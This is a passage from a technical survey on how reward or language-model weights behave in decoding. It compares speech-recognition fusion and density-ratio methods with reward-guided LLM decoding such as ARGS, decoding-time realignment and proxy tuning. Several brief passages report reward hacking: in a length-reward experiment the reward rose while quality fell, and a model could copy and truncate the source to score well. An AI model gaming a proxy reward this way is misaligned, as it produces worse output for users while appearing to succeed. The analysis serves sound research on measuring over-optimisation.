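Khanov and colleagues ran the main sweep on LLaMA-7B, which they had fine-tuned on the preferred answers in a dataset of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. As w increased, the average reward rose to a peak and then fell. The similarity in meaning between each answer and its prompt stayed near the level of ordinary decoding at w = 0.5 and w = 1, but fell when w became too large. Results were similar with k = 10 and k = 40 candidate tokens.

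They chose the w with the highest average reward on validation data, which was 1.5 for LLaMA-7B and 2 for OPT models. At w = 1.5 the average reward was 6.87, compared with 5.73 for greedy search, and GPT-4 rated the steered answer at least as highly as the greedy one in 64% of 300 comparisons.

The average reward in this sweep comes from the same reward model that does the steering. Its decline at high w is therefore not reward hacking, in which the proxy reward keeps rising. Nor can the tilted distribution explain it. The average reward under that distribution is the derivative of log Z(x) with respect to w, and differentiating once more gives

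d/dw (average of r under π_w) = variance of r under π_w

Under exact sampling from the tilted distribution, the average reward changes with w at a rate equal to the reward's variance. A variance is never negative, so raising w could not lower the average reward. The decline must come from choosing one token at a time. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large w favours tokens with an immediate reward, which makes the answer as a whole worse.

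When a sweep is scored by the steering reward, which is only a proxy for quality, the peak marks the w beyond which the procedure stops optimising that reward well. True quality may have peaked at a smaller w, and the sweep could not detect it.

### Changing the weight without retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to sweep w using two language models and no reward model at decode time. They start from the prior and a model already trained towards the tilted distribution at some weight w₀. If the training worked perfectly, the ratio of the two models' probabilities is proportional to exp(w₀ · r). Raising that ratio to a power m multiplies the reward weight by m:

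π_{m·w₀}(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_{w₀}(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^m

In practice the program applies the formula to each token separately. It computes

(1 − m) · log π_ref(token) + m · log π_{w₀}(token)

and samples from the renormalised result. Setting m = 0 gives the prior, m = 1 gives the trained model and m = 2 doubles the reward weight. Running two models doubles the time and memory, and working token by token makes the result approximate.

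Liu and colleagues checked the approximation against models retrained at each weight. In their main tests, w₀ was 10. On summaries of Reddit posts, they varied w from 5 to 100 and had Google's PaLM 2 compare the results on 1,000 posts. The approximation generally matched the retrained models, even above w₀. But the gap between them widened as w rose above w₀ on a different measure, which was how often a model gives the human-preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token.

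In one of their experiments, a nearly pure case of reward hacking, the reward depended only on whether a summary's length fell between 40 and 50. As w increased from 0 to 20, the reward rose steadily while the quality of the summaries, as judged by PaLM 2, fell. A model can satisfy such a reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right length.

A more realistic reward produced a similar failure at high weights. The task was to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without inventing anything. In the example Liu and colleagues give, the model invented content when w was close to zero and wrote a faithful paragraph at w = 20. At w = 50 and above, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray fragments.

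### How the curves compare

The units of w differ between reward models, so only the shapes below are comparable, not the values.

| Experiment | Range of weight | Measure | Result as the weight grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow fusion (McDermott and colleagues) | λ from 0.15 to 0.45 | WER against human transcripts | Improves, is level from 0.25 to 0.35, worsens |
| Density ratio (McDermott and colleagues) | λ from 0 to 1 | WER against human transcripts | Improves, is nearly level from 0.4 to 0.7, worsens |
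| ARGS (Khanov and colleagues) | w from 0 to above 1.5 | The reward that steers | Rises, then falls |
| Length reward (Liu and colleagues) | w from 0 to 20 | The reward that steers | Rises |
| Length reward (Liu and colleagues) | w from 0 to 20 | Quality according to PaLM 2 | Falls |
| Zephyr-7b chat model (Liu and colleagues) | w from 0 to 20 | GPT-4's score for answers | Rises, is nearly level from about 5 to 10 |

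The Zephyr-7b curve looks most like the speech curves, with a broad stretch where the exact weight hardly matters. But the choice of weight within that stretch can still make a large difference on other tasks. The appendix to *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* compares the original model, trained at w = 10, with a version retrained at w = 5. The original scored slightly higher on chat, 7.37 against 7.23 out of 10, so chat scores alone gave no reason to prefer the smaller weight. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the original solved 12.7% of the problems, the retrained version 30.0%, and the prior alone 36.5%.

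Speech engineers face this problem less, because WER counts every kind of word error on the task itself. A chat model has many uses, and a weight that suits one may harm another.

### Whether the best reward weight moves

The best w changes from one system to another, even on the same task. In the Reddit experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one model with a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning, and another with DPO, both at a nominal w of 10. Summaries from the policy-gradient model improved when they increased the weight, while those from the DPO model improved when they reduced it.

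The best weight for ARGS also seems to depend on the reward model and the task. Xu and colleagues, as described earlier, had to use a much smaller weight with a different reward model. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, used ARGS as a baseline and chose its weight by grid search, with w = 1.0 for general helpfulness and 0.5 for two safety tests and two reasoning tests. They report only the chosen values, so we can't tell how much worse other weights performed.

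Lin and Zhang list these weights only by benchmark, although they tested two pairs of language model and reward model. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, ARGS raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 44.1% to 51.4%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a weaker reward model, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 37.3%. Results varied by about one point between runs, so the drop is modest evidence of harm, but the second pair clearly did not match the first pair's large gain. The shrinkage formula above would give a smaller w for the weaker reward model, but because both models changed at once, we can't tell which was responsible.

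The speech results suggest that w should fall when the language model being steered already reflects the preferences in the reward, since λ fell as the recogniser learned voice search. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the one relevant comparison does not support it. Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS added 1.05 points of average reward to the original LLaMA-7B and 1.14 to the version fine-tuned on preferred answers, but a similar gain does not prove that the best weight was the same.

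All these experiments use one weight for a whole benchmark, so they cannot show how much the best w varies between prompts. The algebra implies that it does vary, because the reward has to outweigh the prior, and how strongly the prior favors one answer over another differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose the better answer leads by one point of reward. It overtakes the worse answer at w = 0.69 if the prior makes the worse one twice as probable, but only at w = 3.0 if the prior makes it 20 times as probable. A weight just above 3 would correct both rankings, but it would also let any one-point error in the reward overturn a 20-to-one preference in the prior, including on prompts where the prior was right.

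## What goes wrong when the same preference is counted twice?

A recogniser trained on recordings and their transcripts learns how words sound. It also learns which word sequences are common in the transcripts, and this second kind of knowledge is its internal language model. Bayes' rule shows where it enters the score:

log p(y | x) = log p(x | y) + log p_int(y) − log p(x)

Here p_int is the internal language model. Shallow fusion adds λ · log p_LM(y), so the part of the total score that depends only on the text becomes log p_int(y) + λ · log p_LM(y). As Lei and colleagues point out, an engineer can tune only λ, because the weight of the internal model is fixed inside the network. If the two language models agree, the prior has a total weight of 1 + λ, whereas under Bayes' rule it would be 1.

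Suppose phrase A is ten times as common as phrase B, but the sound favours B by 20 to one. The recogniser alone correctly rates B twice as likely as A. Adding an external language model that also rates A ten times as likely as B, with λ = 0.5, multiplies the odds for A by 10^0.5, or 3.2, so the system outputs A. The output switches from B to A at λ = 0.30, although the external model adds no information that the recogniser lacked.

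If the external model is trained on a different kind of text from the recogniser, the two priors disagree, and the recogniser's own prior still counts in full. The survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) accordingly describes shallow fusion as biased towards the recogniser's original domain.

### Deriving the density ratio

The density ratio method from the previous section replaces the old prior with a new one. McDermott and colleagues derive it by applying Bayes' rule in both the source domain s, on which the recogniser was trained, and the target domain t.

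1. In the source domain, the probability of the sound given the words is p_s(x | y) = p_s(y | x) · p_s(x) / p_s(y).
2. In the target domain, it is p_t(x | y) = p_t(y | x) · p_t(x) / p_t(y).
3. Assume that the same words sound alike in both domains, so that the two are equal. Solving for the unknown p_t(y | x) gives

p_t(y | x) = p_s(y | x) · [p_t(y) / p_s(y)] · [p_s(x) / p_t(x)]

4. The last fraction is the same for every candidate text, so the search can ignore it. In logarithms, the score is

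log p_s(y | x) + log p_t(y) − log p_s(y)

If the two domains are identical, the last two terms cancel and the recogniser's score is unchanged. Shallow fusion would still add the language model's score and so overcount the prior.

With separately tuned weights, the density ratio reduced WER on spoken search queries to 12.5%, two points below shallow fusion. It also removed the extra deletions that shallow fusion had caused and cut insertions from 4.1% to 2.9%.

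### Estimating the internal model by removing the sound

The density ratio method subtracts the score of a separate network trained on the recogniser's training transcripts, which may not match the prior inside the recogniser. In *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) estimate the prior from the recogniser itself. Computing it exactly would mean averaging the recogniser's predictions over every possible audio input, so they approximate it by removing the acoustic input.

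One of their recognisers is a transducer. Its encoder turns the sound into a set of numbers, its prediction network does the same for the preceding tokens, and a joint network adds the two and scores each possible next token. To estimate the internal model, the program sets the encoder's contribution to zero, discards the blank symbol's score and normalises the rest into probabilities that depend only on the preceding tokens. In the other recogniser, an attention-based encoder-decoder, the program zeroes the summary of the sound that the decoder receives at each step. The estimate is good if the network's response to sound and text together is close to the sum of its responses to each alone.

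During beam search, the program then scores each candidate token with

log p(token | sound, text so far) + λ_ext · log p_LM(token | text so far) − λ_int · log p_int(token | text so far)

Meng and colleagues trained both recognisers on 30,000 hours of speech from Microsoft services, including voice search, dictation and meetings. For the out-of-domain tests they used LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and an external language model trained on more than 800 million words of book text. For dictation and meetings, which resemble the training speech, the external model came from two billion words of mostly conversational text. These are the transducer's WERs in per cent, with the weight of the added model and then that of the subtracted model in brackets:

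| Test set | No external model | Shallow fusion | Density ratio | Internal model subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 8.97 | 7.53 (0.12) | 6.74 (0.17, 0.07) | 6.36 (0.30, 0.14) |
| LibriSpeech, noisier | 20.23 | 18.88 (0.07) | 18.07 (0.20, 0.12) | 17.01 (0.24, 0.12) |
| Dictation | 16.16 | 15.77 (0.03) | 15.64 (0.21, 0.19) | 14.70 (0.26, 0.20) |
| Meetings | 20.64 | 20.47 (0.02) | 20.60 (0.03, 0.02) | 19.97 (0.08, 0.03) |

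Subtracting the internal model lowered WER by up to a relative 15.5% out of domain and 6.8% in domain, compared with shallow fusion. On dictation, shallow fusion could use the external model only at a weight of 0.03, but the best weight rose to 0.26 when the internal model was subtracted. The internal model was subtracted at a weight of 0.20, so the net weight on text was still only 0.06. Subtraction let the external model replace much of the internal one with little change in the overall balance between text and sound, which helps explain the gain.

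The encoder-decoder also improved, from 5.33% to 4.87% on clean LibriSpeech, but its external weight barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.18. Its estimated internal model was crude, with a perplexity of 796.7 on held-out text from the training domain, compared with 99.4 for the transducer's and 30.1 for a separate language model trained on the same transcripts. Subtracting the crude estimate still worked better than subtracting the more accurate separate model. A likely reason is that the correction has to remove the prior that the recogniser actually applies, which a better model of the transcripts may match less closely.

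Meng, Kanda and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, made the internal model easier to remove. They trained the recogniser to predict transcripts both with and without the audio, which lowered the internal model's perplexity to 52.0 in the transducer and 46.1 in the encoder-decoder. With subtraction, the new training cut the transducer's WER on clean LibriSpeech from 6.36% to 5.30%. Better subtraction cannot explain the whole improvement, because the training also lowered WER from 8.97% to 8.37% with no external model.

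Adding a second acoustic score, as Lei and colleagues did, is an alternative to subtraction because it gives the sound more weight relative to the internal model. If the two acoustic models agree and the added one has a weight of one, the internal model counts half as much relative to the sound. Futami and Kawahara (2026), in *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*, do the addition and subtraction on the network's parameters before decoding, which avoids running extra language models.

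### Guiding a model that has already learned the reward

Most chat models have already been through preference training, so a program that guides one with a reward may be repeating a preference that the model already contains. Suppose training worked perfectly and produced the tilted distribution with reward weight w₁, written π₁. Its log-probability already contains w₁ · r(x, y). Guiding this model with the same reward at weight w₂ adds w₂ · r(x, y), and the total is

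log π_ref(y | x) + (w₁ + w₂) · r(x, y) + a constant for the prompt

The weights add. If both are 10, the effective weight is 20, as if the KL penalty in training had been half as strong.

The three answers from the first section show how counting the preference twice can do harm. If tuning used w = 1, guiding the tuned model again at w = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. If C is the fabrication, tuning raises average true reward from 0.30 to 0.38, but guidance then lowers it to 0.27, below where it started. The guided model's KL divergence is 1.06 nats from the original prior but only 0.24 nats from the tuned model, so the change looks small if it is measured from the tuned model.

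Best-of-N has the same problem. It can make an answer at most N times as likely, but that limit is relative to the model that supplies the drafts. If training has already made a bad answer 1,000 times as likely as under the original prior, best-of-16 could make it up to 16,000 times as likely.

In speech recognition, the prior should count once under Bayes' rule. Nothing fixes the correct weight of a reward, so reaching a total weight of 20 in two steps is no worse than choosing 20 at the outset. The danger is that an engineer tunes or copies w₂ as if w₁ were zero. If w₁ is known and the desired total is w, the right setting is w₂ = w − w₁, which is negative if training has already applied a weight greater than w.

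### Different rewards and imperfect training

The reward used at decode time, r₂, often differs from the one used in training, r₁. The exponent is then w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂. If b is the slope of a straight-line fit of r₂ against r₁ across answers, the effective weight on r₁ is w₁ + b · w₂, and the part of r₂ that r₁ does not predict has weight w₂. For example, if the rewards have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, b is 0.5, so r₁ has an effective weight of 15 when both weights are 10.

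A second reward can still be worth adding, because its errors may partly cancel those of the first. Suppose each reward equals true quality plus an error of the same typical size, and both weights are 10, so quality has a total weight of 20. The combined error then has a spread about 14 times that of a single error if the two errors are independent, and 20 times if they are identical. Two reward models trained on the same human choices may share faults, such as overrating long answers, and guidance would then add those faults in full.

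Imperfect training makes w₁ uncertain. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that any tuned model can be written as its base tilted by an implicit reward, log[π₁(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. This implicit reward may differ from the one training was meant to maximise, so adding w₂ to the nominal w₁ could be misleading. The two summarisers in the previous section suggest this, since they had the same nominal weight but needed opposite corrections. In principle, one can check by sampling answers and fitting the implicit reward against r. The slope estimates the weight that training actually achieved.

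### What happens to tuned models in practice

Berdoz and colleagues trained four models with DPO on each of six preference datasets, at a nominal weight of 10, then compared ways of decoding from them, including three that add further guidance. Best-of-2 used a reward model trained on the same preferences as DPO. Another method appears to raise the ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities to the fourth power, for a nominal total weight of 40. Their own method chooses among plausible tokens by this ratio alone, which is the limit of a very large weight.

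Counting the preference again usually raised the average score on a separate evaluation reward. Best-of-2 averaged higher than greedy decoding in 22 of the 24 combinations, and the fourth-power method did so in all 24. Using the ratio alone scored highest in every combination.

On AlpacaEval, an independent judge preferred the ratio method to greedy decoding in 73% to 77% of comparisons for six of eight tuned models and in 54% for a seventh. For the smallest model, Qwen 0.6B trained on the Nectar dataset, the method won only 44%, even though it raised the average evaluation reward from 0.09 to 1.68 and its answers scored higher on that reward 84% of the time. This pattern would be expected from reward hacking, but it appeared in only one model. It fits the observation in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) that smaller models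 often show clearer signs of over-optimisation in DPO-style training.

Berdoz and colleagues did not vary the training and decoding weights together in their main comparison, so their results do not show whether the two add as the formula predicts.

### Borrowing the difference from smaller models

Mitchell and colleagues' method, emulated fine-tuning, gives a large untuned model the effect of preference training that only a small model has received. At each step, the program scores the next token with

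log π_large + log π_small,tuned − log π_small

and samples from the normalised result. The last two terms are the small model's implicit reward. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the same formula under the name proxy tuning. The models need a shared vocabulary, but the large one needs no further training.

Reordering the terms shows the match with the density ratio:

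| Part of the score | Density ratio | Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | Recogniser trained on the source domain | Small tuned model |
| Prior subtracted | Language model of the source text | Small untuned model |
| Prior added | Language model of the target text | Large untuned model |

In both columns, a new prior replaces the one already inside the first model. Simply adding the scores of the large untuned and small tuned models would count ordinary English twice, as shallow fusion does. The formula also assumes that the large model is untuned, because adding the same difference to a large chat model would count the preference training twice.

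Both methods work with all three weights at one, but weights of one were far too large in McDermott and colleagues' recogniser. The difference may arise because emulated fine-tuning does not have to estimate the old prior, since the small untuned model is usually the exact network from which tuning began.

Mitchell and colleagues tested three model families on everyday requests and factual questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. On average, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from replacing the small tuned model with a large tuned one. Liu, Han and colleagues combined the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the 7-billion-parameter pair. This raised the large model's win rate on open-ended instructions from 3.7% to 88.0%, close to the large chat model's 90.4%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, but the chat model reached 51.8%. Averaged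 over five measures, proxy tuning closed 88.1% of the gap to the chat model at this size and 91.1% with the 13-billion-parameter model.

The new prior has to contain something useful for the task. On a test of writing Python functions, a 7-billion-parameter code model solved 68.9% of problems when allowed ten attempts at each. Combining it with a 13-billion-parameter general model lowered this to 65.7%. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining does not help once a model has specialised in code.

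They also varied the weight on the difference between the small models, which is close to a direct test of overcounting because a weight of 2 counts the preference training twice. On TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, the share of truthful answers kept rising as the weight went from 0.2 to 2.0, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest that too much tuning makes the model decline to answer more often. An engineer who measured only truthfulness would see no harm in counting the training twice.

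Mitchell and colleagues mixed two implicit rewards, weighting helpfulness by λ and harmlessness by 1 − λ. Because the weights sum to one, a preference common to both rewards counts only once, whatever the value of λ.

### When both probabilities are tiny

Subtracting any log-probability can give a huge score to a token that is very unlikely under both models. This risk led Berdoz and colleagues to restrict their choice of tokens. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) met the same problem in *Contrastive Decoding*, which subtracts a small language model's log-probabilities from a large one's. Small models are more prone to repetition and drifting off topic, so a token that is much more likely under the large model than under the small one is often a good choice.

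The token with the largest difference in log-probability between the two models can also be absurd. In a passage about Barack Obama, where the next token should have been the year "1961", the largest difference was 10.6, for "NetMessage". The large model gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The opposite error is that obvious continuations score too low. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the correct ending of "unicorn" scored only 0.0006.

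Li and colleagues therefore allow only tokens to which the large model gives at least a tenth of the probability it gives its top choice. This excludes "NetMessage", and when the large model gives "orn" a probability of 99%, "orn" is the only token allowed. Text from GPT-2 XL scored 0.92 with this restriction and 0.01 without it on MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely generated text resembles human text. Berdoz and colleagues use the same rule with the same threshold.

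Subtraction can also remove useful tendencies. When Li and colleagues subtracted a smaller summarisation model from a larger one, the summaries scored worse than those from ordinary beam search, because both models' most likely outputs were already good.

The density ratio and emulated fine-tuning are less exposed because they add two log-probabilities for each one they subtract. Suppose the large untuned model and the small tuned model both give a token a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the small untuned model gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Before normalisation, emulated fine-tuning gives the token a weight of about 0.0001. That is 37,500 times its probability under the large model, but still far below the weight of any sensible choice, so a search for the top token would not select it. But if a hundred tokens had the same fault, a sampler might pick one of them at about 1% of steps, often enough to spoil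 many long answers.

Mitchell and colleagues looked for such damage in their Llama 2 models. Their filter finds the smallest set of tokens that covers a chosen share of the small tuned model's probability, and applies the ratio of large to small untuned probabilities only to those tokens. Without the filter, GPT-4 counted 0.300 factual errors per prompt. The count fell slightly to 0.289 with a share of 95%, but rose to 0.352 at 90% and 0.348 at 80%. Helpfulness stayed between 66.8 and 67.2 in all four settings.

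## Should the weight act on each token or on finished answers?

A weighted score can influence the search at every step, as in shallow fusion, or it can be used to choose among finished candidates that the main model has generated. Speech engineers call the second method rescoring, and translation researchers call it reranking. Reward-guided decoding that scores each token corresponds to shallow fusion, and best-of-N corresponds to rescoring.

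### Fusion and rescoring in speech recognition

In *An Analysis of Incorporating an External Language Model into a Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Kannan, Wu and colleagues (2017) compared fusion, which applies the language model at each token, with rescoring a list of finished transcripts. On recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, rescoring reduced errors, but fusion reduced them more, lowering WER from 10.3% to 6.9%. They attribute the difference to the beam search, which sometimes drops the correct opening words early, so the correct transcript never reaches the list. With fusion, the language model can raise the score of that opening while it is still in the beam.

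On Google voice search, where the recogniser had trained on 15 million utterances, fusion with a neural language model lowered WER from 7.7% to 7.0%. Rescoring the fused system's list of candidate transcripts with a second language model, about 70 times as large, gave no further gain. Fusing the larger model directly had lowered WER to 7.2%, so it contained useful information, but the neural model had apparently already supplied it.

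Toshniwal, Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Techniques for Language Model Integration in Encoder-Decoder Speech Recognition*, also looked at the other transcripts left in the beam. They calculated the oracle WER, which is the WER of a perfect chooser that always picks the best of the eight final candidates. Besides shallow fusion they tested cold fusion, which trains the recogniser from scratch with the language model's internal state as an extra input. These are their results on about 14,000 voice searches, in per cent:

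| System | WER | WER after rescoring | Oracle WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 5.6 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Shallow fusion | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Cold fusion | 5.3 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

Rescoring alone achieved two-thirds of the gain from shallow fusion, although it used a different language model. Shallow fusion improved the top transcript but made the list as a whole slightly worse, and the oracle WER also rose on dictation, from 1.5% to 1.6%. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that fusion can pull poor transcripts into the beam if the language model strongly favours them. Fusion can therefore find candidates that rescoring a list would miss, including some bad ones. These small differences in speech suggest that best-of-N will gain less from guided drafts than from ordinary ones if reward guidance has the same effect.

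### A score that needs the whole sentence

Experiments in translation had the opposite result with a different kind of added score. In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) combined a translation network with a language model and a channel model, which estimates the probability of the source sentence given a translation. They trained the channel model on complete sentence pairs but also applied it to unfinished translations.

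In that setting, the translation network usually proposed ten next tokens for each of five partial translations. The program then scored all 50 extensions with

(1/t) · log p(y | x) + (λ/s) · [log p(x | y) + log p(y)]

and kept the best five. Here t is the number of tokens translated so far, s is the number in the source, and λ applies to the channel model and the language model together. The division matters because log p(y | x) accumulates with every new token, while the channel model scores the entire source at every step. Without it, the balance between the two shifts as the translation grows, and BLEU fell from 36.2 to 35.1.

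For comparison, Yee and colleagues used the same models to rerank 50 finished translations. These are the BLEU scores for German–English news:

| Scores used | At every step | Reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Translation network | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| With language model | 35.2 | 36.0 |
| With language and channel models | 36.2 | 37.7 |

Together, the added models gained 1.9 BLEU when applied at every decoding step and 3.2 when used to rerank finished candidates. Reranking with both models also improved with longer candidate lists, scoring 40.8 with five candidates and 43.2 with 100 on an earlier year's news.

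Even the language model helped more when it reranked finished translations than when it scored each token, unlike in Kannan and colleagues' speech experiment. Yee and colleagues attribute this to "explaining away", in which a very fluent opening causes the system to give too little weight to the source. Reranking limits how much the language model can distort the output, because it chooses only from translations that the translation network generated.

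One experiment tested whether unfinished text was a problem for the channel model by reranking complete translations using scores for only the first part of each. As that part got longer, BLEU rose much more with the channel model included than with the translation network and language model alone.

Training on unfinished text only partly helped. A channel model trained on every possible opening of each translation predicted the source slightly better than the ordinary channel model from short openings, but the advantage disappeared after 15 tokens, and it was 5.7 BLEU worse when given complete translations. Scoring every extension is also slow. Bhosale, Yee and colleagues (2020) reported a slowdown of up to ten times in *Language Models not just for Pre-training*, and removed it with approximations.

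A language model's score is a sum over tokens, so the score of an unfinished answer is part of the final score. A channel model's score is not a sum over the tokens of the translation, and an ordinary reward model's score is not a sum over the tokens of the answer. By analogy with the channel model, an ordinary reward model should work better for choosing among finished answers (best-of-N) than for weighting each token, unless it has been trained to score unfinished answers.

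### What an unfinished answer is worth

The tilted distribution determines what the score of an opening, or prefix, ought to be. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write the exact next-token probability as a ratio of two sums. The numerator adds up the tilted probabilities of all answers that begin with the current text and the new token, and the denominator those of all answers that begin with the current text. Substituting the formula for the tilted distribution gives

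P(token | x, text so far) ∝ π_ref(token | x, text so far) · E[exp(w · r)]

where E is the average over the ways the prior would complete the answer after that token. The exact prefix score is therefore log E[exp(w · r)]. It already contains w, so it needs no further weight, but a program can only approximate it.

A simpler score is the value V of a prefix, which Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) define in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* as the average reward when the prior generates the rest. They prove that sampling each token in proportion to π_ref · exp(w · V) gives the best trade-off between increasing V and limiting that token's KL divergence from the prior. They acknowledge that this per-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-answer objective behind RLHF.

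A small example shows how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose the next token is A or B, each with prior probability 0.5. After A, a completion sampled from the prior has a 10% chance of earning reward 2 and otherwise earns 0. After B, every completion earns reward 1.

- Exact tilting compares 0.1 · exp(2w) + 0.9 for A with exp(w) for B. At w = 1 these are 1.64 and 2.72, so A has probability 0.38. At w = 4 they are 299 and 54.6, and A has probability 0.85.
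- Guidance by average future reward compares exp(0.2w) with exp(w). A has probability 0.31 at w = 1 and 0.04 at w = 4.

The average is misleading because it is computed over continuations sampled from the prior alone, whereas exact tilting also applies the reward to later tokens. At w = 4, an answer that starts with A ends with reward 2 in 99.7% of cases under exact tilting, compared with 10% under the prior. Exact tilting favours A once w exceeds log 9, or about 2.20, but the average favours B at every positive weight. If both procedures tilt the rest of the answer exactly, the mean reward at w = 4 is 1.84 for exact tilting and 1.04 for the average.

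For small w, a series expansion shows where the error comes from:

(1/w) · log E[exp(w · r)] = average reward + (w/2) · variance of reward + terms in higher powers of w

The average-based score keeps only the first term, so its error grows with w and is larger for prefixes whose completions vary more in reward. On the reward scale, the exact value of A is 0.49 at w = 1 and 1.43 at w = 4, and it approaches 2 as w increases.

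The variance term is the same whether a high reward goes to a good answer or an overrated one. If the reward of 2 belongs to a fabrication, exact tilting at w = 4 will usually produce it, while the average-based guide will usually avoid it. A less accurate approximation can therefore be safer at a high weight, although this follows from the formula, not from an experiment.

Methods that choose among finished answers need no prefix score, but they have to draw a rare good answer before selecting it. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) quotes an upper bound of log(1 + v/N) on the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to the output of soft best-of-N, where N is the number of draws and v is the variance of exp(w · r) under the prior divided by the square of its average. In the example, v is 0.45 at w = 1 and 13.3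 at w = 4, so reducing the bound to 0.11 nats takes 4 draws at w = 1 and 118 at w = 4. A larger weight therefore increases the number of draws needed when choosing among finished answers, and it increases the prefix error when weighting each token.

### Training a reward model on prefixes

An ordinary reward model may not estimate any of these prefix scores. Rashid and colleagues prove that training on comparisons between complete answers does not determine the scores of unfinished ones. A model could score every prefix as zero, assign the true reward only at the last token, and still fit the training data perfectly. Guiding each token with that model would change nothing until the final token.

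The proof shows only that this can happen. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) compared the scores that a general-purpose reward model, trained on human preferences, gave to partial and finished answers to 50 prompts. The two were positively correlated, and the correlation rose steadily as the partial answers grew longer. Prefix scores from such a model are therefore informative, but they are least reliable at the start of an answer.

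Mudgal and colleagues train a separate prefix scorer. One version is trained on answers sampled from the prior to predict the final reward from every prefix. Another is trained to match each prefix's value to the average value one token later, using the real reward at the end. Both scorers identified the preferred of two complete answers about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the original reward model. Yee and colleagues' prefix-trained channel model also lost accuracy on complete text.

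Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry loss but apply it to prefixes, assuming that a prefix of the preferred answer is preferred to the prefix of the same length from the rejected answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that an answer starting with one prefix beats an answer starting with the other. The resulting decoder still does not match a single tilted distribution, because each prefix length has a different tilted distribution.

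They compared this method with ARGS, which uses a whole-answer reward model at every token, and with others. A separate reward model gave these average scores over 100 prompts per task:

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding, token by token | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Reward model trained on prefixes | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
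| Best-of-10 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes improved on ARGS clearly for summaries but only slightly for dialogue and UltraFeedback, where best-of-10 was far ahead. GPT-4's judgements agreed, preferring the prefix-trained method to best-of-10 in 55% of comparisons on summaries, but only 36% on dialogue (with 11% ties) and 29% on UltraFeedback (with 19% ties). Best-of-10 often needs more computation. It adds nine times the computation of a single answer, whereas scoring ten candidate tokens at each step added 0.47 times for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.3 times for a much smaller language model with the same type of reward model.

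Rashid and colleagues also tested English–German translation, using human corrections of translations as the preferred answers. Greedy decoding scored 31.7 BLEU, ARGS 29.4 and the prefix-trained model 33.2. We would expect this order from Yee and colleagues' results, but the evidence is weak because each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

The autoregressive reward model of Xu and colleagues scores every token, so every prefix has a score. They compared it with Transfer-Q, which extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 more tokens and scores the results. Their method won 66% of comparisons and lost 28%. It took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 130.5 seconds for Transfer-Q.

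A prefix score of this kind can still differ from the exact one, because the reward model's probability for a prefix sums the probabilities of all its completions without weighting them by the prior. In the two-token example, an autoregressive reward model that had learned the rewards perfectly would give the three possible answers probabilities proportional to exp(2), exp(0) and exp(1). The two answers that begin with A would have 76% of the total, although the good one is unlikely under the prior. Xu and colleagues' trained models need not behave like this ideal one.

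*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes to score a prefix by its best possible completion. It adds a training constraint that ties each prefix's score to the highest score one token later, so the decoder does not have to search through completions. This also ignores how improbable the best completion is. The example gives A these probabilities under the four scores:

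| Prefix score | w = 1 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, log E[exp(w · r)] | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Average future reward | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Best completion | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Ideal autoregressive reward model | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The average undervalues a risky opening at high weights, and the last two scores overvalue it at low ones.

### Choosing one block at a time

Blocks of tokens are a middle option between single tokens and whole answers. Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise method samples K continuations of M tokens each from the prior, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats. When M covers the whole answer, this is best-of-K.

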